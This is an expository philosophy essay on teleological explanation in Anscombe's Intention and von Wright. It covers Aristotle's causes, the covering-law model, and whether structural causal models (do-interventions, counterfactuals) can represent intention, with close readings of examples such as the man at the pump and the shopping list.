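# Intention, action and final causation in Anscombe and von Wright, and whether causal models can capture them

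## What did Anscombe and von Wright set out to explain, and what is a causal model?

An explanation can give the cause of an event or the purpose of an action, and some questions can be answered either way. If someone asks "Why is the water boiling?", both "because the stove is on" and "to cook noodles" can be true answers. The stove is heating the water, but the noodles are still in the packet. Even if the guests cancel and the noodles are never cooked, "to cook noodles" still correctly explains why someone put the water on. Philosophers call an explanation that gives an action's purpose a teleological explanation.

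G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and G. H. von Wright's *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) are two of the best-known defences of the view that teleological explanation differs in kind from causal explanation. On this view, a purpose is not a cause inside the agent. Much of the later literature disputes this. The dispute now also involves causal models, an exact notation for causes developed by statisticians and computer scientists. Several researchers have tried to define intention in this notation, or to extend it so that it can represent intention.

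### Aristotle's causes, and the one that science dropped

Aristotle treated causes as answers to the question "why?" and recognised four kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates them with a bronze statue. The bronze is the material cause and the shape is the formal cause. The efficient cause is where the change comes from. The final cause is what the work is done for, so the artisan makes the mould and melts the bronze for the sake of the statue. Lombrozo and Carey (2006) quote Aristotle's everyday example of a man who walks about in order to be healthy.

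As the Wabash Center's *The Four Causes* points out, only the efficient cause sounds much like what people now mean by "cause". The match is loose, because modern causes are usually events, whereas Aristotle thought the most accurate name for the statue's efficient cause was the art of bronze-casting, the knowledge the artisan uses. Here, "efficient cause" has the modern sense of whatever brings an event about, as the flame brings about the boiling.

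Aristotle's final causes did not require anyone to have a purpose in mind. He argued from regularity that they exist in nature. An opponent might say that rain falls because vapour cools and only happens to make the corn grow, and that teeth likewise only happen to be useful. Aristotle replied that sharp teeth regularly grow at the front and broad ones at the back, the arrangement that suits the animal's eating, and that coincidence cannot explain a regularity. This does not prove that nature has ends, but anyone who rejects them needs another explanation, which Darwin eventually supplied.

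Modern science generally does without final causes. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) quotes the biologist Jacques Monod, for whom scientific method rests on refusing to interpret phenomena by their purposes. Monod called this refusal a postulate, because no experiment could show that nature contains no purpose, and he admitted that it fits badly with organisms that visibly pursue ends. The removal of final causes therefore looks more like a decision about method than a discovery. Even so, twentieth-century scientists often treated purposive vocabulary as suspect, as *A Matter of Time* (2026) notes. Removing final causes also made human action awkward to explain, since people do boil water in order to cook noodles.

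### Raising an arm

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that my arm goes up whenever I raise it, and asked what is left of the action once we take away the movement. Something seems to be left, because my arm can also go up when a doctor lifts it or a muscle twitches. A tempting answer is that what is left is an inner event, a decision or act of will that comes just before the movement and causes it. If that is right, final causes need no separate treatment, because "to cook noodles" would refer to an efficient cause in the cook's mind.

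The question can also be taken more modestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes two projects. One is to build actions out of events that involve no agent. The other is to assume that someone is raising an arm and ask what makes the raising intentional. A philosopher can think the first project hopeless and still expect an answer to the second, more modest question.

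Anscombe (1919–2001), a British philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein and translated the *Investigations* into English, wrote *Intention* to oppose the view that an intention is an inner event. She argues that introspection is useless for explaining what intention is. In her view, calling an action intentional does not mention an extra feature that it has at the time, and it is a mistake to look for the "real" intention in something that starts the movement. In the same part of the book, she asks whether there is any difference between letting one's arm drop and lowering it at exactly the speed at which it would fall, since the arm would look the same on film in both cases.

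Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, gives one of Anscombe's reasons for denying that an intention is a mental event that causes the action. If it were, people could easily be ignorant of their own intentions, as they often are of causes. Such ignorance does occur, but it is the exception, and human life would be hard to make sense of if it were the rule. The argument is not decisive by itself, because a defender of inner causes could reply that intentions, like toothaches, are inner events that people seldom overlook. But that defender still has to explain why agents normally know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. Anscombe's own account treats intention as an aspect of the action and starts from a special sense of the question "Why?" that applies only to intentional actions.

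### Explanation by general laws

Von Wright, born in Helsinki in 1916, was professor of philosophy there and in Cambridge. Unlike Anscombe, he was writing against the covering-law model, a theory of explanation that Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) had stated in its classic form in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*.

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, so the mercury has more room and its surface sinks; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands a good deal more than glass does. Part of this explanation consists of particular conditions, such as the glass tube, the mercury in it and the hot water. The rest consists of general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Put together, they logically entail that the mercury will fall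 and then rise. In general:

- L1, L2, … (general laws)
- C1, C2, … (conditions that hold beforehand or at the time)
- Therefore E (the event to be explained)

The deduction must require the laws, and the premises must be testable and true. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded from this that explanation and prediction have the same form, and differ only in whether E is already known when someone gives the argument. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" is therefore incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

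The essay, which a later anthology reprinted as Hempel and Oppenheim's *The Logic of Explanation*, applies the same account to people by including an agent's motives among the conditions. Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, but physicists cannot directly observe the charges on two attracting metal spheres either, and use indirect tests to establish them. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that "teleological" is a misnomer for such explanations if it suggests that they are not causal, or that the future determines the present. On their account, the noodles answer is short for roughly this explanation: the cook wanted noodles and believed that boiling water was the way to get them; people with such wants and beliefs, in such circumstances, turn on the stove; so the cook turned on the stove.

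The middle premise is the problem, because nobody can state a law of that kind that holds without exception. According to Raatikainen's *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, von Wright's starting point was Hempel's 1942 argument that the covering-law model also applies to explanation in history. Von Wright distinguished a Galilean tradition, which explains by causes and laws, from an Aristotelian one, which explains by ends. He accepted the covering-law model for natural science, but for history and the social sciences he proposed practical inference, in which an action follows from what the agent intends and what the agent believes is necessary to achieve it.

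Raatikainen reports that philosophers of science now agree almost universally that the covering-law model, von Wright's target, fails even for the natural sciences. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm but does not cause it; a drop in air pressure causes both. Biologists and doctors also routinely give causal explanations with few strict laws to cite. The accounts that have since gained ground explain causation in terms of what would change if someone intervened, and von Wright's own theory of causation is one of their precursors. A defender of his thesis can therefore no longer rely on showing that actions escape explanation by general law, since much ordinary causation does too. The defender has to contrast the explanation of action with causal models instead.

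### Variables, arrows and equations

A causal model mathematically describes what depends on what in a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the method to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl is among those who shaped its present form.

A standard teaching example, the subject of KDnuggets' *Why Ice Cream Is Linked to Shark Attacks* (2019), starts from the observation that shark attacks are more common when ice cream sells well. Ice cream does not attract sharks, and sharks do not sell ice cream. Hot weather sends people to the ice-cream stand and also into the sea. A model of this needs variables, which are quantities that can take different values. Four will do, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: H (the day is hot), I (ice-cream sales are high), S (there are swimmers in the sea) and A (a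 shark attacks someone). It also needs a rule for each variable, and some made-up numbers help:

- H is 1 on half of all days, for reasons outside the model.
- I = H, except on one day in ten, when chance reverses it (a discount on a cold day, a broken freezer on a hot one).
- S = H.
- A = S × N, where N is 1 on the 2% of days when a shark comes close to shore.

These rules are the structural equations. Each equation has an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right, and the equals sign works in one direction only, so heat determines whether there are swimmers, not the reverse. Whatever the modeller leaves unexplained (the weather, chance events at the ice-cream stand, the movements of sharks) enters as noise. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) defines a structural causal model as consisting of the variables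 of interest, a noise term for each variable, a function that computes each variable from its causes and its noise, and a probability distribution for each noise term. To keep the calculations short, the swimmers variable has no noise term here.

Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph:

I ← H → S → A

Whether a cause counts as "direct" depends on which variables the model includes. Without S, the arrow would run straight from H to A. The graph is also acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Modellers usually require this, and it guarantees that the noise values determine the values of all the other variables.

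### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose someone observes sales and attacks without intervening. Nine in ten days with high sales are hot, so an attack happens on 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% of them. Only one in ten days with low sales is hot, so an attack happens on 0.2% of them. Attacks are therefore nine times as likely on days with high sales, and an insurer who knew only the sales figures would be right to take them into account.

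Now suppose the town council gives ice cream away every day. The model represents this by an intervention, which Pearl writes do(I = 1). The intervention replaces the equation for I with the constant 1 and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, the arrow from H to I disappears, because the weather no longer affects how much ice cream people get. Half of all days are still hot, so the chance of an attack is 0.5 × 2% = 1%. It is also 1% under do(I = 0), when the council bans ice cream. In winter, H is 0, so S is 0, so A is 0, however much ice cream the council gives away. Closing the beach, do(S = 0), prevents every attack.

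The 1.8% and the 1% differ because seeing high sales is evidence of heat, while producing them is not. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, compares this difference between seeing and doing with Anscombe's point that raising my arm is not the same as watching it rise.

Causal models also answer questions about what would have happened on a particular occasion. One August afternoon, ice-cream sales are high and a shark bites a swimmer. Would the attack have happened if the ice-cream stand had stayed shut? Compagno and Zennaro answer such questions in two steps. The first is to infer the noise from the facts. The attack means that there were swimmers and that a shark was close to shore, and the swimmers mean that the day was hot. The second step is to hold the noise fixed, set I to 0 and recompute. A is still 1, so the attack would have happened anyway. If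 S is set to 0 instead, A becomes 0. These claims are counterfactuals, which belong to the last of the three levels Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining.

### The kitchen as a causal model

The kitchen example can be written in the same notation. The stove has an arrow to the boiling water and another to the gas bill, and the water has an arrow to the noodles. With equations added, the model correctly predicts what would have happened to the noodles if the stove had been off. But the arrows to the water and the gas bill are of the same kind, so the model doesn't show that the cook meant to boil the water and didn't mean to run up a bill. Nor does anything in the model count as failure. In an example of Compagno's, a boulder that rolls past a tree has not failed to hit it. A ruined dinner in the model is likewise just a variable with the value 0.

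An arrow from the noodles back to the stove would create a cycle, and it would also be false, because the noodles don't cause the stove to be on. Writing do(stove = on) comes closer, because it at least represents an intervention. But do() is an operation on the model from outside, and it doesn't represent why anyone performs it. Compagno and Zennaro explicitly state that standard structural causal models represent neither agents nor intentions.

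The obvious fix is to add a variable for the cook's intention, with an arrow from it to the stove. Philosophers who take reasons to be causes, most prominently Donald Davidson, don't object to that arrow in principle, but Anscombe and von Wright do. If they are right, where, if anywhere, does a causal model represent what the cook acts in order to achieve?

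## What makes an action intentional, according to Anscombe?

Anscombe opens *Intention* by distinguishing three uses of the concept (§1). We can express an intention for the future, as when the cook says "I'm going to make noodles". We can say that someone acted intentionally, as when a guest remarks that the cook turned on the stove intentionally. We can also give the intention with which someone acted, as when another guest asks why the cook turned on the stove and hears "to make noodles". Anscombe warns that a philosopher who studies only one of these uses will probably make claims about intention that are false of the other two.

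It doesn't follow that "intention" has three meanings. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2009) contrasts it with "bank", which has unrelated senses. *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention* (Melamed, 2020) treats Anscombe's conviction that "intention" has a single meaning as the frame for all of *Intention*. Anscombe thinks the temptation to speak of "different senses" here shows only that philosophers don't yet understand the concept.

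Holton notes in *Anscombe II* that philosophers usually pick one use of "intention" as basic and define the others in terms of it. Davidson started in 1963 from the intention with which someone acts, and Michael Bratman, a later philosopher of action, started from intentions as states of mind. Anscombe instead moves between the three uses, and in §23 she concludes that they are equivalent "to a certain extent". If someone asks why I am going upstairs, it makes no difference whether I reply "I'm going to fetch my camera", "I'm fetching my camera" or "in order to fetch my camera". The equivalence is only partial because people also form intentions that they never act on.

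### Where to begin

Anscombe first tries to separate expressions of intention from predictions (§§2–4). Grammar doesn't distinguish them, because the same sentence can be either. Speaks shows this with two continuations of "I am going to fail this exam". The sentence is a prediction if the student adds "I've failed all the others", which is evidence that the failure will happen, and an expression of intention if the student adds "I want to annoy my parents", which is a reason for bringing it about. But this contrast only helps someone who already knows what a reason for acting is.

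In §4 of *Intention*, Anscombe says that an enquiry into intention should first consider what a man physically does, though most people would put this last. Anyone can look at a man and say what he is doing, and the description will usually also fit what he intends to do. Speaks objects that the way we find out about something does not settle what it is. Physicists detect electrons by the blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on blips. This would be a good objection if Anscombe were offering a proof, but she is choosing a starting point, and whether it is a good one depends on the account that follows.

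### The question "Why?" and the answers that refuse it

In §5 Anscombe proposes that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. She admits that this is not enough, because asking which sense of "Why?" is meant is the same as asking what a reason for acting is. *Anscombe's Intention*, an online teaching essay from God and the Good Life, quotes her example of the difficulty. Someone asked "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" answers, "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." This explains the accident, and it isn't evidence that the cup was going to fall, but we would hesitate to call it a reason for acting. Yet we can't rule it out just because it mentions something earlier, since "He killed my father" does too, and that can be someone's reason for killing a man.

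She therefore approaches the special sense indirectly, through answers that refuse the question by showing that it doesn't apply.

One such answer is "I was not aware I was doing that" (§6). Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines spraying a lawn with what he takes to be weed killer. A neighbour asks, "Why are you spraying grass killer on your lawn?" and he answers, "This is grass killer!?" He knows that he is spraying his lawn, and could have given a reason if the neighbour had asked about that. So he sprays the lawn intentionally and sprays grass killer on it unintentionally, although he is only doing one thing.

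Anscombe holds that an action is intentional under a description. In her example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are still the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether an event is intentional without specifying a description of it.

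Another way to refuse the question is to say "I only observed that I was doing it". People know about the contractions that move food through the gut, if at all, from observation or from being told. In an example from Speaks, a physiotherapy patient watches in a mirror as a machine moves her arm in circles. She learns that her arm is moving in the same way a bystander would, so the question "Why are you doing that?" does not apply.

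People also say "It was involuntary", but "involuntary" is so close to "not intentional" that using it would assume what Anscombe is trying to explain (§7). So in §8 she picks out a class of involuntary movements by other means, using what she calls non-observational knowledge. People can usually tell whether their knee is bent without looking, and without relying on a tingle that serves as a sign. In the same way, someone falling asleep may notice the sudden jerk that the whole body sometimes gives, but they can know what caused it only by observation or by learning some physiology. By contrast, someone who jumps back when a crocodile leaps and barks knows at once both that they jumped and what made them jump.

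Holton doubts whether the knee example is sound. Many philosophers and psychologists count the sense of bodily position as a form of perception, so it may be a kind of observation. Anscombe's test for observation is whether it involves a sensation that one can describe separately from what one learns by it, and Holton points out that peripheral vision may fail this test too. But Anscombe's argument requires only a difference between learning of a movement as an onlooker would and knowing of it more directly, and the example of the patient at the mirror illustrates that difference well enough. It is much harder to explain how agents know what they are doing when they act intentionally. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge and leaves it to the second half of the book.

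### Mental causes and motives

These refusals do not exclude the case of the cup. The person who knocked it over knew about the jump without observation, and also knew what caused it. Anscombe calls this kind of causation mental causality (§§9–11). A mental cause is whatever people would mention if asked what led up to an action, thought or feeling of theirs. It may be a thought, an image or an event outside them, such as a knock at the door.

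Feelings can have mental causes too, and these need not be what the feelings are about. Anscombe describes a child who was frightened of some red stuff on the stairs, though a misheard remark by the nurse had caused the fear.

Anscombe distinguishes motives from mental causes and divides them into three kinds (§§12–14). Some look back, such as revenge ("he killed my brother") or gratitude. Others, such as friendship or curiosity, she calls interpretative. Someone who says "He did it out of friendship" is inviting the listener to see the action in a certain light, not reporting an episode that came before it. Motives that look forward, such as "to fetch my camera", are the intentions with which people act.

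Revenge is the hard case because, like a mental cause, it points to a past event. Anscombe thinks it differs from a mental cause because it involves ideas of good and harm. The avenger thinks of the brother's death as something bad and of killing the person responsible as harm done in return. Without those thoughts, "he killed my brother" would not be the avenger's reason. But someone who knocks over a cup because a face at the window startled them needn't have thought that doing so would harm or benefit anyone.

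She allows that the boundary is sometimes blurred (§15). "I put it down because he told me to" might report something close to a reflex, or it might give a considered reason. Commentators disagree about how much she is claiming. Speaks reads these sections as showing only that some reasons are not mental causes, which would leave open whether they are causes of another kind. Singh takes her to hold that reasons are not causes at all. On this reading, even if something were both a reason and a cause, its being a cause would have nothing to do with what made it a reason. The text supports Singh's reading, at least about motives. In her summary of §12, Anscombe writes that a motive "is not a cause at all". People do say "his love of truth caused him to speak", but on her account they mean that in speaking he was showing his love of truth. Davidson thought she was wrong about this.

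### No particular reason

In §16 Anscombe describes the special sense of "Why?" more fully. The question has this sense if the answer interprets the action, mentions something future, or mentions something past in a way that involves good or harm. It doesn't have this sense if the answer gives evidence or states a cause, including a mental cause.

A man doodling spirals on an envelope is surely drawing them intentionally, yet if someone asks him why, he may well say "for no particular reason". Anscombe replies that he has still answered the question "Why?", just as I answer the question of how much money is in my pocket by saying "none" (§17). He could have refused the question by saying that he hadn't noticed he was drawing. He would not be refusing it if he said "I don't know why I did it". Singh concludes that, for Anscombe, acting intentionally is broader than acting for a reason.

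However, "for no particular reason" is not always an acceptable answer (§18). Suppose a neighbour carries all her furniture into the garden at midnight, arranges it by height and says that she did it for no particular reason. Although her sentence is good English, we can't make sense of her.

Anscombe argues in §20 that intentional actions could not all be like doodling, done for no particular reason. If "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave to her question "Why?", neither the question nor intentional action would exist. Nothing would separate doodling from gasping, which people also know about without observation. Speaks thinks she has shown less than this. People who only ever acted idly might lack the concept of an intentional action, but their actions might still be intentional, just as there could be gold in a world where nobody had the concept of gold. Anscombe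 would presumably deny that intention is like gold, but to do so she needs the claim, which she defends only later, in §47, that "intentional" refers to a way of describing events.

In §21, Anscombe rejects the Aristotelian proof that a person's actions must all have one final end. She keeps the weaker conclusion that, if there is intentional action at all, people must sometimes do one thing for the sake of another.

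### What would contradict an intention

In §22, Anscombe states a condition for doing one thing for the sake of another. Suppose a woman says that she is doing P in order that Q, and someone tells her, "But if you do P, Q won't happen." She can dispute this, or she can admit it and either stop or look for another way to bring about Q. But she can't accept it, carry on doing P, and still maintain that she is doing P in order that Q. For example, if I know my camera is in the basement, I am not going upstairs to fetch it, even if I say I am.

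The condition concerns what the agent accepts, even if it is false. Someone can go upstairs to fetch a camera even if, unknown to them, it is in the basement. The agent can also be badly wrong about how things work. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, takes §22 to allow that an ignorant enough person might believe a dignified official who claimed to be cancelling an eclipse. But someone who has no idea how P might lead to Q can at best hope for Q while doing P. This part of the book is the easiest to formalize, and some later definitions of intention in causal models turn it into a counterfactual test.

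### The man at the pump

In §23 Anscombe combines these ideas in her best-known example. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison that has no noticeable effects until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house are the leaders of a powerful state, who are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has worked out that, with these people dead, better men will take over and govern well, and he has told the pumper all this. Meanwhile, muscles with Latin names are contracting in the pumper's arm, its shadow on a rockery looks oddly like a face, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

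Many true descriptions are available, and the question "Why?" sorts them. If you ask the man why he is contracting those muscles or making a face on the rocks, he will probably say that he didn't know he was. Four of the descriptions survive, and they fall into an order:

- A: he is moving his arm up and down
- B: he is operating the pump
- C: he is replenishing the water supply
- D: he is poisoning the inhabitants

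He can answer "Why are you doing A?" with B, "Why are you doing B?" with C, and so on to D. Answers to the question "How?" go in the reverse order. He is poisoning them by filling their cistern, and he is filling it by working the pump. An agent reasoning from an end to the means also follows this reverse order.

In §26, Anscombe says that the man performs one action with four descriptions, not four actions. Moving his arm is how he poisons the people in the house, because the pump feeds the cistern and the water is poisoned. Each description after the first gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. The last, D, gives his intention under all the earlier descriptions too, so "to poison them" also answers "Why are you moving your arm?"

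The example's political content reflects the origins of *Intention*. Wiseman, who has written a guide to the book, shows that it grew out of Anscombe's public fight in 1956 against Oxford's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, one defence of Truman she encountered was that he hadn't killed anybody in Hiroshima and had merely signed a piece of paper. The pumping example shows why "merely" is wrong. "Signing a piece of paper" is an A description of what Truman did, and its truth doesn't rule out the descriptions further down the series.

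If you ask the man why he is poisoning the inhabitants, he may say that it is to get good men into power, or to secure a good life for everyone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy ends the series where the answers no longer describe anything that is happening now. After that, they only give the intention with which he acts. Millgram ends it a little later. He counts bringing down the regime as part of the action and leaves out only the good life for everyone, because the man no longer understands how the one is supposed to lead to the other. Anscombe raises a puzzle that makes it hard to settle this by time alone (§24): when exactly does the man poison the inhabitants? He seems to be poisoning them already while he pumps, although nobody has yet drunk the water. If he can be poisoning them before anyone is ill, it isn't obvious why "he is bringing down the government" can become true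 only after they die.

In a variant of the example (§25), the man pumping also knows that the water is poisoned, but when someone asks him about it he says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." He can't plead ignorance, but his answer doesn't mark the poisoning as intentional, since he doesn't pump in order to poison anyone. He is like the cook, who knows about the gas bill but doesn't cook in order to run it up. Asking "Why?" lets us separate intended effects from merely foreseen ones, which we could not do with the arrows in the kitchen model.

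Anscombe denies that people can settle what their intentions are just by what they say, aloud or silently, so this doesn't give murderers an easy excuse (§27). A man might say to himself "I hereby intend only to earn my wages" as a joke, or to calm his nerves, and his action would be the same as before. His behaviour is also evidence of what he intends, so if he keeps checking that the poison has dissolved properly, nobody should believe that he is only doing his job.

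### A form of description

The pump also helps explain Anscombe's compressed argument in §19 that intentional actions have no extra feature that makes them intentional. Suppose such a feature turned a bare movement, such as muscles contracting in an arm, into an intentional action. Actions are intentional only under some description, so the feature would have to select the right one, say "poisoning the inhabitants". But nothing about the muscles connects them with poisoning, and a feature added from outside need not fit anything else that is going on. In Millgram's illustration, the right extra feature could then make chopping vegetables in my kitchen part of my commute.

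Millgram admits that the argument, taken by itself, fails to convince most readers. It fails because philosophers who believe in inner intentions think that an intention guides the movement as it unfolds, and so must fit it closely. Speaks makes a similar point about waving. If an arm movement counts as a wave because an intention to greet somebody caused it in the right way, then the connection between that intention and the description "waving" is not accidental. At most, then, §19 refutes the view that an intention is merely attached to a movement that could have gone with any other intention.

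Anscombe gives her alternative in §§46–47, where she says that the term "intentional" refers to a form of description of events. Describing someone as building a house or writing on a blackboard already uses the concept of a human action, so "Why?" applies to the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds "greeting", "hiring" and "sending for", and even "dropping" and "placing". We would not have these words without the concept of intention. So we do not first see bare movements and then work out which of them had intentions behind them.

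For Anscombe, the order that a description of an intentional action picks out is there in the action itself. The man is moving his arm in order to work the pump, and not in order to cast a shadow, whether or not anybody describes him. This is also why she can discuss intention in animals in the same section. Nobody can ask a cat "Why?", but people can see that it is crouching in order to catch a bird, and that description has the same form.

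Millgram relates this to Aristotle's four causes. He reads an intention as the formal cause of an action, the arrangement that makes it the action it is, as the shape makes the bronze a statue. If he is right, a variable for the cook's intention, with an arrow from it to the stove, misrepresents the intention by treating it as an additional part of the action, when Anscombe sees it as the arrangement of the parts.

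### Is the definition circular?

Anscombe's definition still depends on a sense of "Why?" that asks for reasons for acting, and she conceded in §5 that nobody can explain this sense without already knowing what a reason for acting is. Speaks tries to avoid this problem by defining intentional action in terms of non-observational knowledge alone. On this version, people do something intentionally if and only if they know without observation both that they are doing it and why they are doing it.

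Speaks then argues that the rebuilt definition is false. People who fall from dizziness may feel the dizziness bringing them down, and so know that they are falling and why, but they don't fall on purpose. People who deceive themselves about their motives act on purpose without knowing why. The definition also seems to explain things in the wrong order. If I know without looking that I am walking to the fridge, the natural explanation is that I am doing it intentionally, in which case the knowledge can't be what makes it intentional.

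Anscombe's fuller account in §§16–17 can deal with the two counterexamples. She has ruled out answers that state causes, such as "Because I was dizzy". The self-deceived person gives a false answer, but even "I don't know why I did it" would not have counted as refusing the question. Both replies, however, depend on telling reasons from causes and on recognising the special sense of "Why?", which the definition was meant to explain. The fuller account therefore avoids the simpler version's mistakes only by becoming circular.

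Anscombe's defenders accept that her account is circular but deny that this is harmful. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, follows Wiseman in reading the book as a grammatical investigation in Wittgenstein's sense. Such an investigation sets out the order in a practice that speakers have already mastered, rather than building a concept out of simpler ones, and the sense of "Why?" becomes clearer with each case she goes through. Melamed explains how the three uses from §1 support each other. When I ask "Why are you writing?", I assert that you are writing, which is a claim about an intentional action. You can reject that claim or reply with an expression of intention, such as "I must let my sister know". My question and your answer together yield the statement that you are writing to let your sister know, which gives the intention with which you act. All three uses appear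 in this exchange, and none is prior to the others.

This is a reasonable defence of the account as an explanation of a concept. Nobody can explain buying without mentioning selling, but someone who had never seen a shop could still learn a good deal from hearing how the two are related. The defence is less helpful against a philosopher who thinks that reasons are causes. That philosopher can accept the whole series from A to D and still ask what makes it true that the man moves his arm because of the poison and not because of his wages, when he knows about both. Anscombe thinks that nothing further is needed, since explanations by reasons are a distinct kind of explanation. As Singh describes the disagreement, causalists think they are a special sort of ordinary causal explanation.

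## How do agents know what they are doing, and how do they reason to it?

The man at the pump knows, without observing himself, that he is moving his arm to poison the household. Anscombe thinks people know everything they do intentionally in this way. In the first half of *Intention* she uses this kind of knowledge mainly to identify the actions to which her question "Why?" applies. From §28 on, she tries to explain how such knowledge is possible.

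### Knowing without looking

Anscombe's model is the knowledge people have, without observation, of the position of their limbs. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the idea to Wittgenstein, who noticed that he could gently swing his index finger back and forth, feel almost nothing, and still describe the movement exactly. For Wittgenstein, "knowing" how the finger was moving meant only being able to describe it.

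Anscombe also thinks there is a point in speaking of knowledge only where someone might merely think that they knew. People can say where they feel a pain without evidence, but she doesn't call that knowledge, because there is normally no room for them to be wrong. There is room for error about the position of my legs, since I may sincerely report that they are crossed when anyone who looks can see that they aren't.

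Anscombe holds that we know our intentional actions as we know the position of our limbs, without observation but not infallibly. In one of her examples, someone hears me moving about and asks what I am doing, and I reply, "Opening the window." I can say this without watching my hands, but I could be wrong, because the window may be stuck.

Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, argues that Anscombe can't have meant that we know what we are doing through our bodily sense of where our limbs are. The paper examines a theory of this kind by Hanna Pickard. One argument against it is that feedback from the muscles takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before her arm moves. Pickard could reply that knowing what one is going to do differs from knowing what one is doing.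 Newstead's stronger argument is that what agents know usually extends far beyond their bodies, and often leaves out the details of their movements. The man at the pump knows that he is filling a cistern but not which muscles he is using, and his arm would feel the same if the water were running into a ditch.

### An action is a change in the world

If I am opening the window, the window is opening. Other people have to look to know that, so why don't I? One answer is that I know without observation what I intend, but learn by observation what is actually happening.

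Anscombe rejects the answer that I know only my intention without looking, because then I wouldn't know without looking that I was opening the window (§29). Her formula is "I do what happens". When what is happening is also what I would say I am doing, my doing it and its happening are the same thing. She also rejects the idea that I "do", in some special sense, whatever I think I am doing. If I believe that I am moving my toe and the toe stays still, I am not moving it in any sense.

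Anscombe still leaves observation a large role. The man at the pump relies on testimony and observation for the connection between his means and his end, since somebody told him that the water was poisoned and he knows from experience what pumps do. But once he correctly believes that working the handle will poison the household, she thinks he can know that he is poisoning them without observing it.

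Causalists can offer a simple explanation of this. If I am aware of intending to open the window, and such intentions ordinarily cause me to open it reliably, then I am entitled to believe, without looking, that I am opening it. Newstead discusses a theory of this type by Christopher Peacocke and finds it foreign to Anscombe's approach, because it treats the intention as a separate state that comes before the action and produces it. In a causal model, the intention would be a common cause, with one arrow to the movement and another to the belief, just as hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and the number of swimmers. This would explain why the belief is usually true. But it would also make agents unusually well-informed forecasters of their own movements, and Anscombe thinks that agents and forecasters go wrong in different ways.

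### The shopper and the detective

In §32 of *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the man's list includes butter and he has bought margarine. His mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective has written "butter", he should make exactly that change, because his mistake is in the record. This holds whether the man wrote his own list, which makes it an expression of intention, or got it from his wife, which makes it an order.

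Philosophers now say that the lists have different directions of fit. The purchases should match the shopper's list, while the detective's list should match the purchases. Campbell considers this metaphor misleading and points out that it is John Searle's, although people often credit it to Anscombe. Anscombe herself contrasts a mistake in performance with a mistake in judgement, a distinction she attributes to Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus.

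The contrast also applies to what people say about their present actions. If someone says "Now I press Button A" but presses Button B, we would normally say they had pressed the wrong button, not that they had misdescribed their action. Anscombe thinks modern philosophers have missed this because of their "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge", on which the facts always come first and knowledge has to conform to them.

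Teichman thinks this person knew that they were pressing Button A, because on his reading a slip in execution leaves the agent's knowledge of the description intact. Schwenkler, in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, thinks they did not know it, because what they said was false and nobody can know what is false. He concludes that they made a mistake in judgement as well as in performance. Schwenkler's reading is better, because Anscombe set out to explain knowledge of what actually happens, and she writes that a man pumping into a broken pipe says something untrue if he claims to be replenishing the water supply. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, though, since Teichman treats "I knew, but now I stand corrected" as equivalent to "I thought I knew".

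The shopping list example therefore shows what should be corrected when an intention and an action don't match, but not how someone can know without checking that they do match. Anscombe says that to understand practical knowledge we must first understand practical reasoning (§33).

### Reasoning that ends in an action

Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, begins with Anscombe's complaint that philosophers mistake practical reasoning for ordinary reasoning that happens to end in "I ought to do such-and-such". She follows Aristotle in taking the conclusion to be an action. The cook's reasoning might go like this:

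- Noodles would make a good supper for the guests.
- Noodles need boiling water.
- Turning on this stove will boil the water.
- So the cook turns on the stove.

The cook's premises mention something he or she wants and the means of getting it. A teacher could write the same premises on a blackboard as an exercise, without anyone acting on them. In practical reasoning proper, the premises are "on active duty", as Anscombe puts it, and they show the point of the action.

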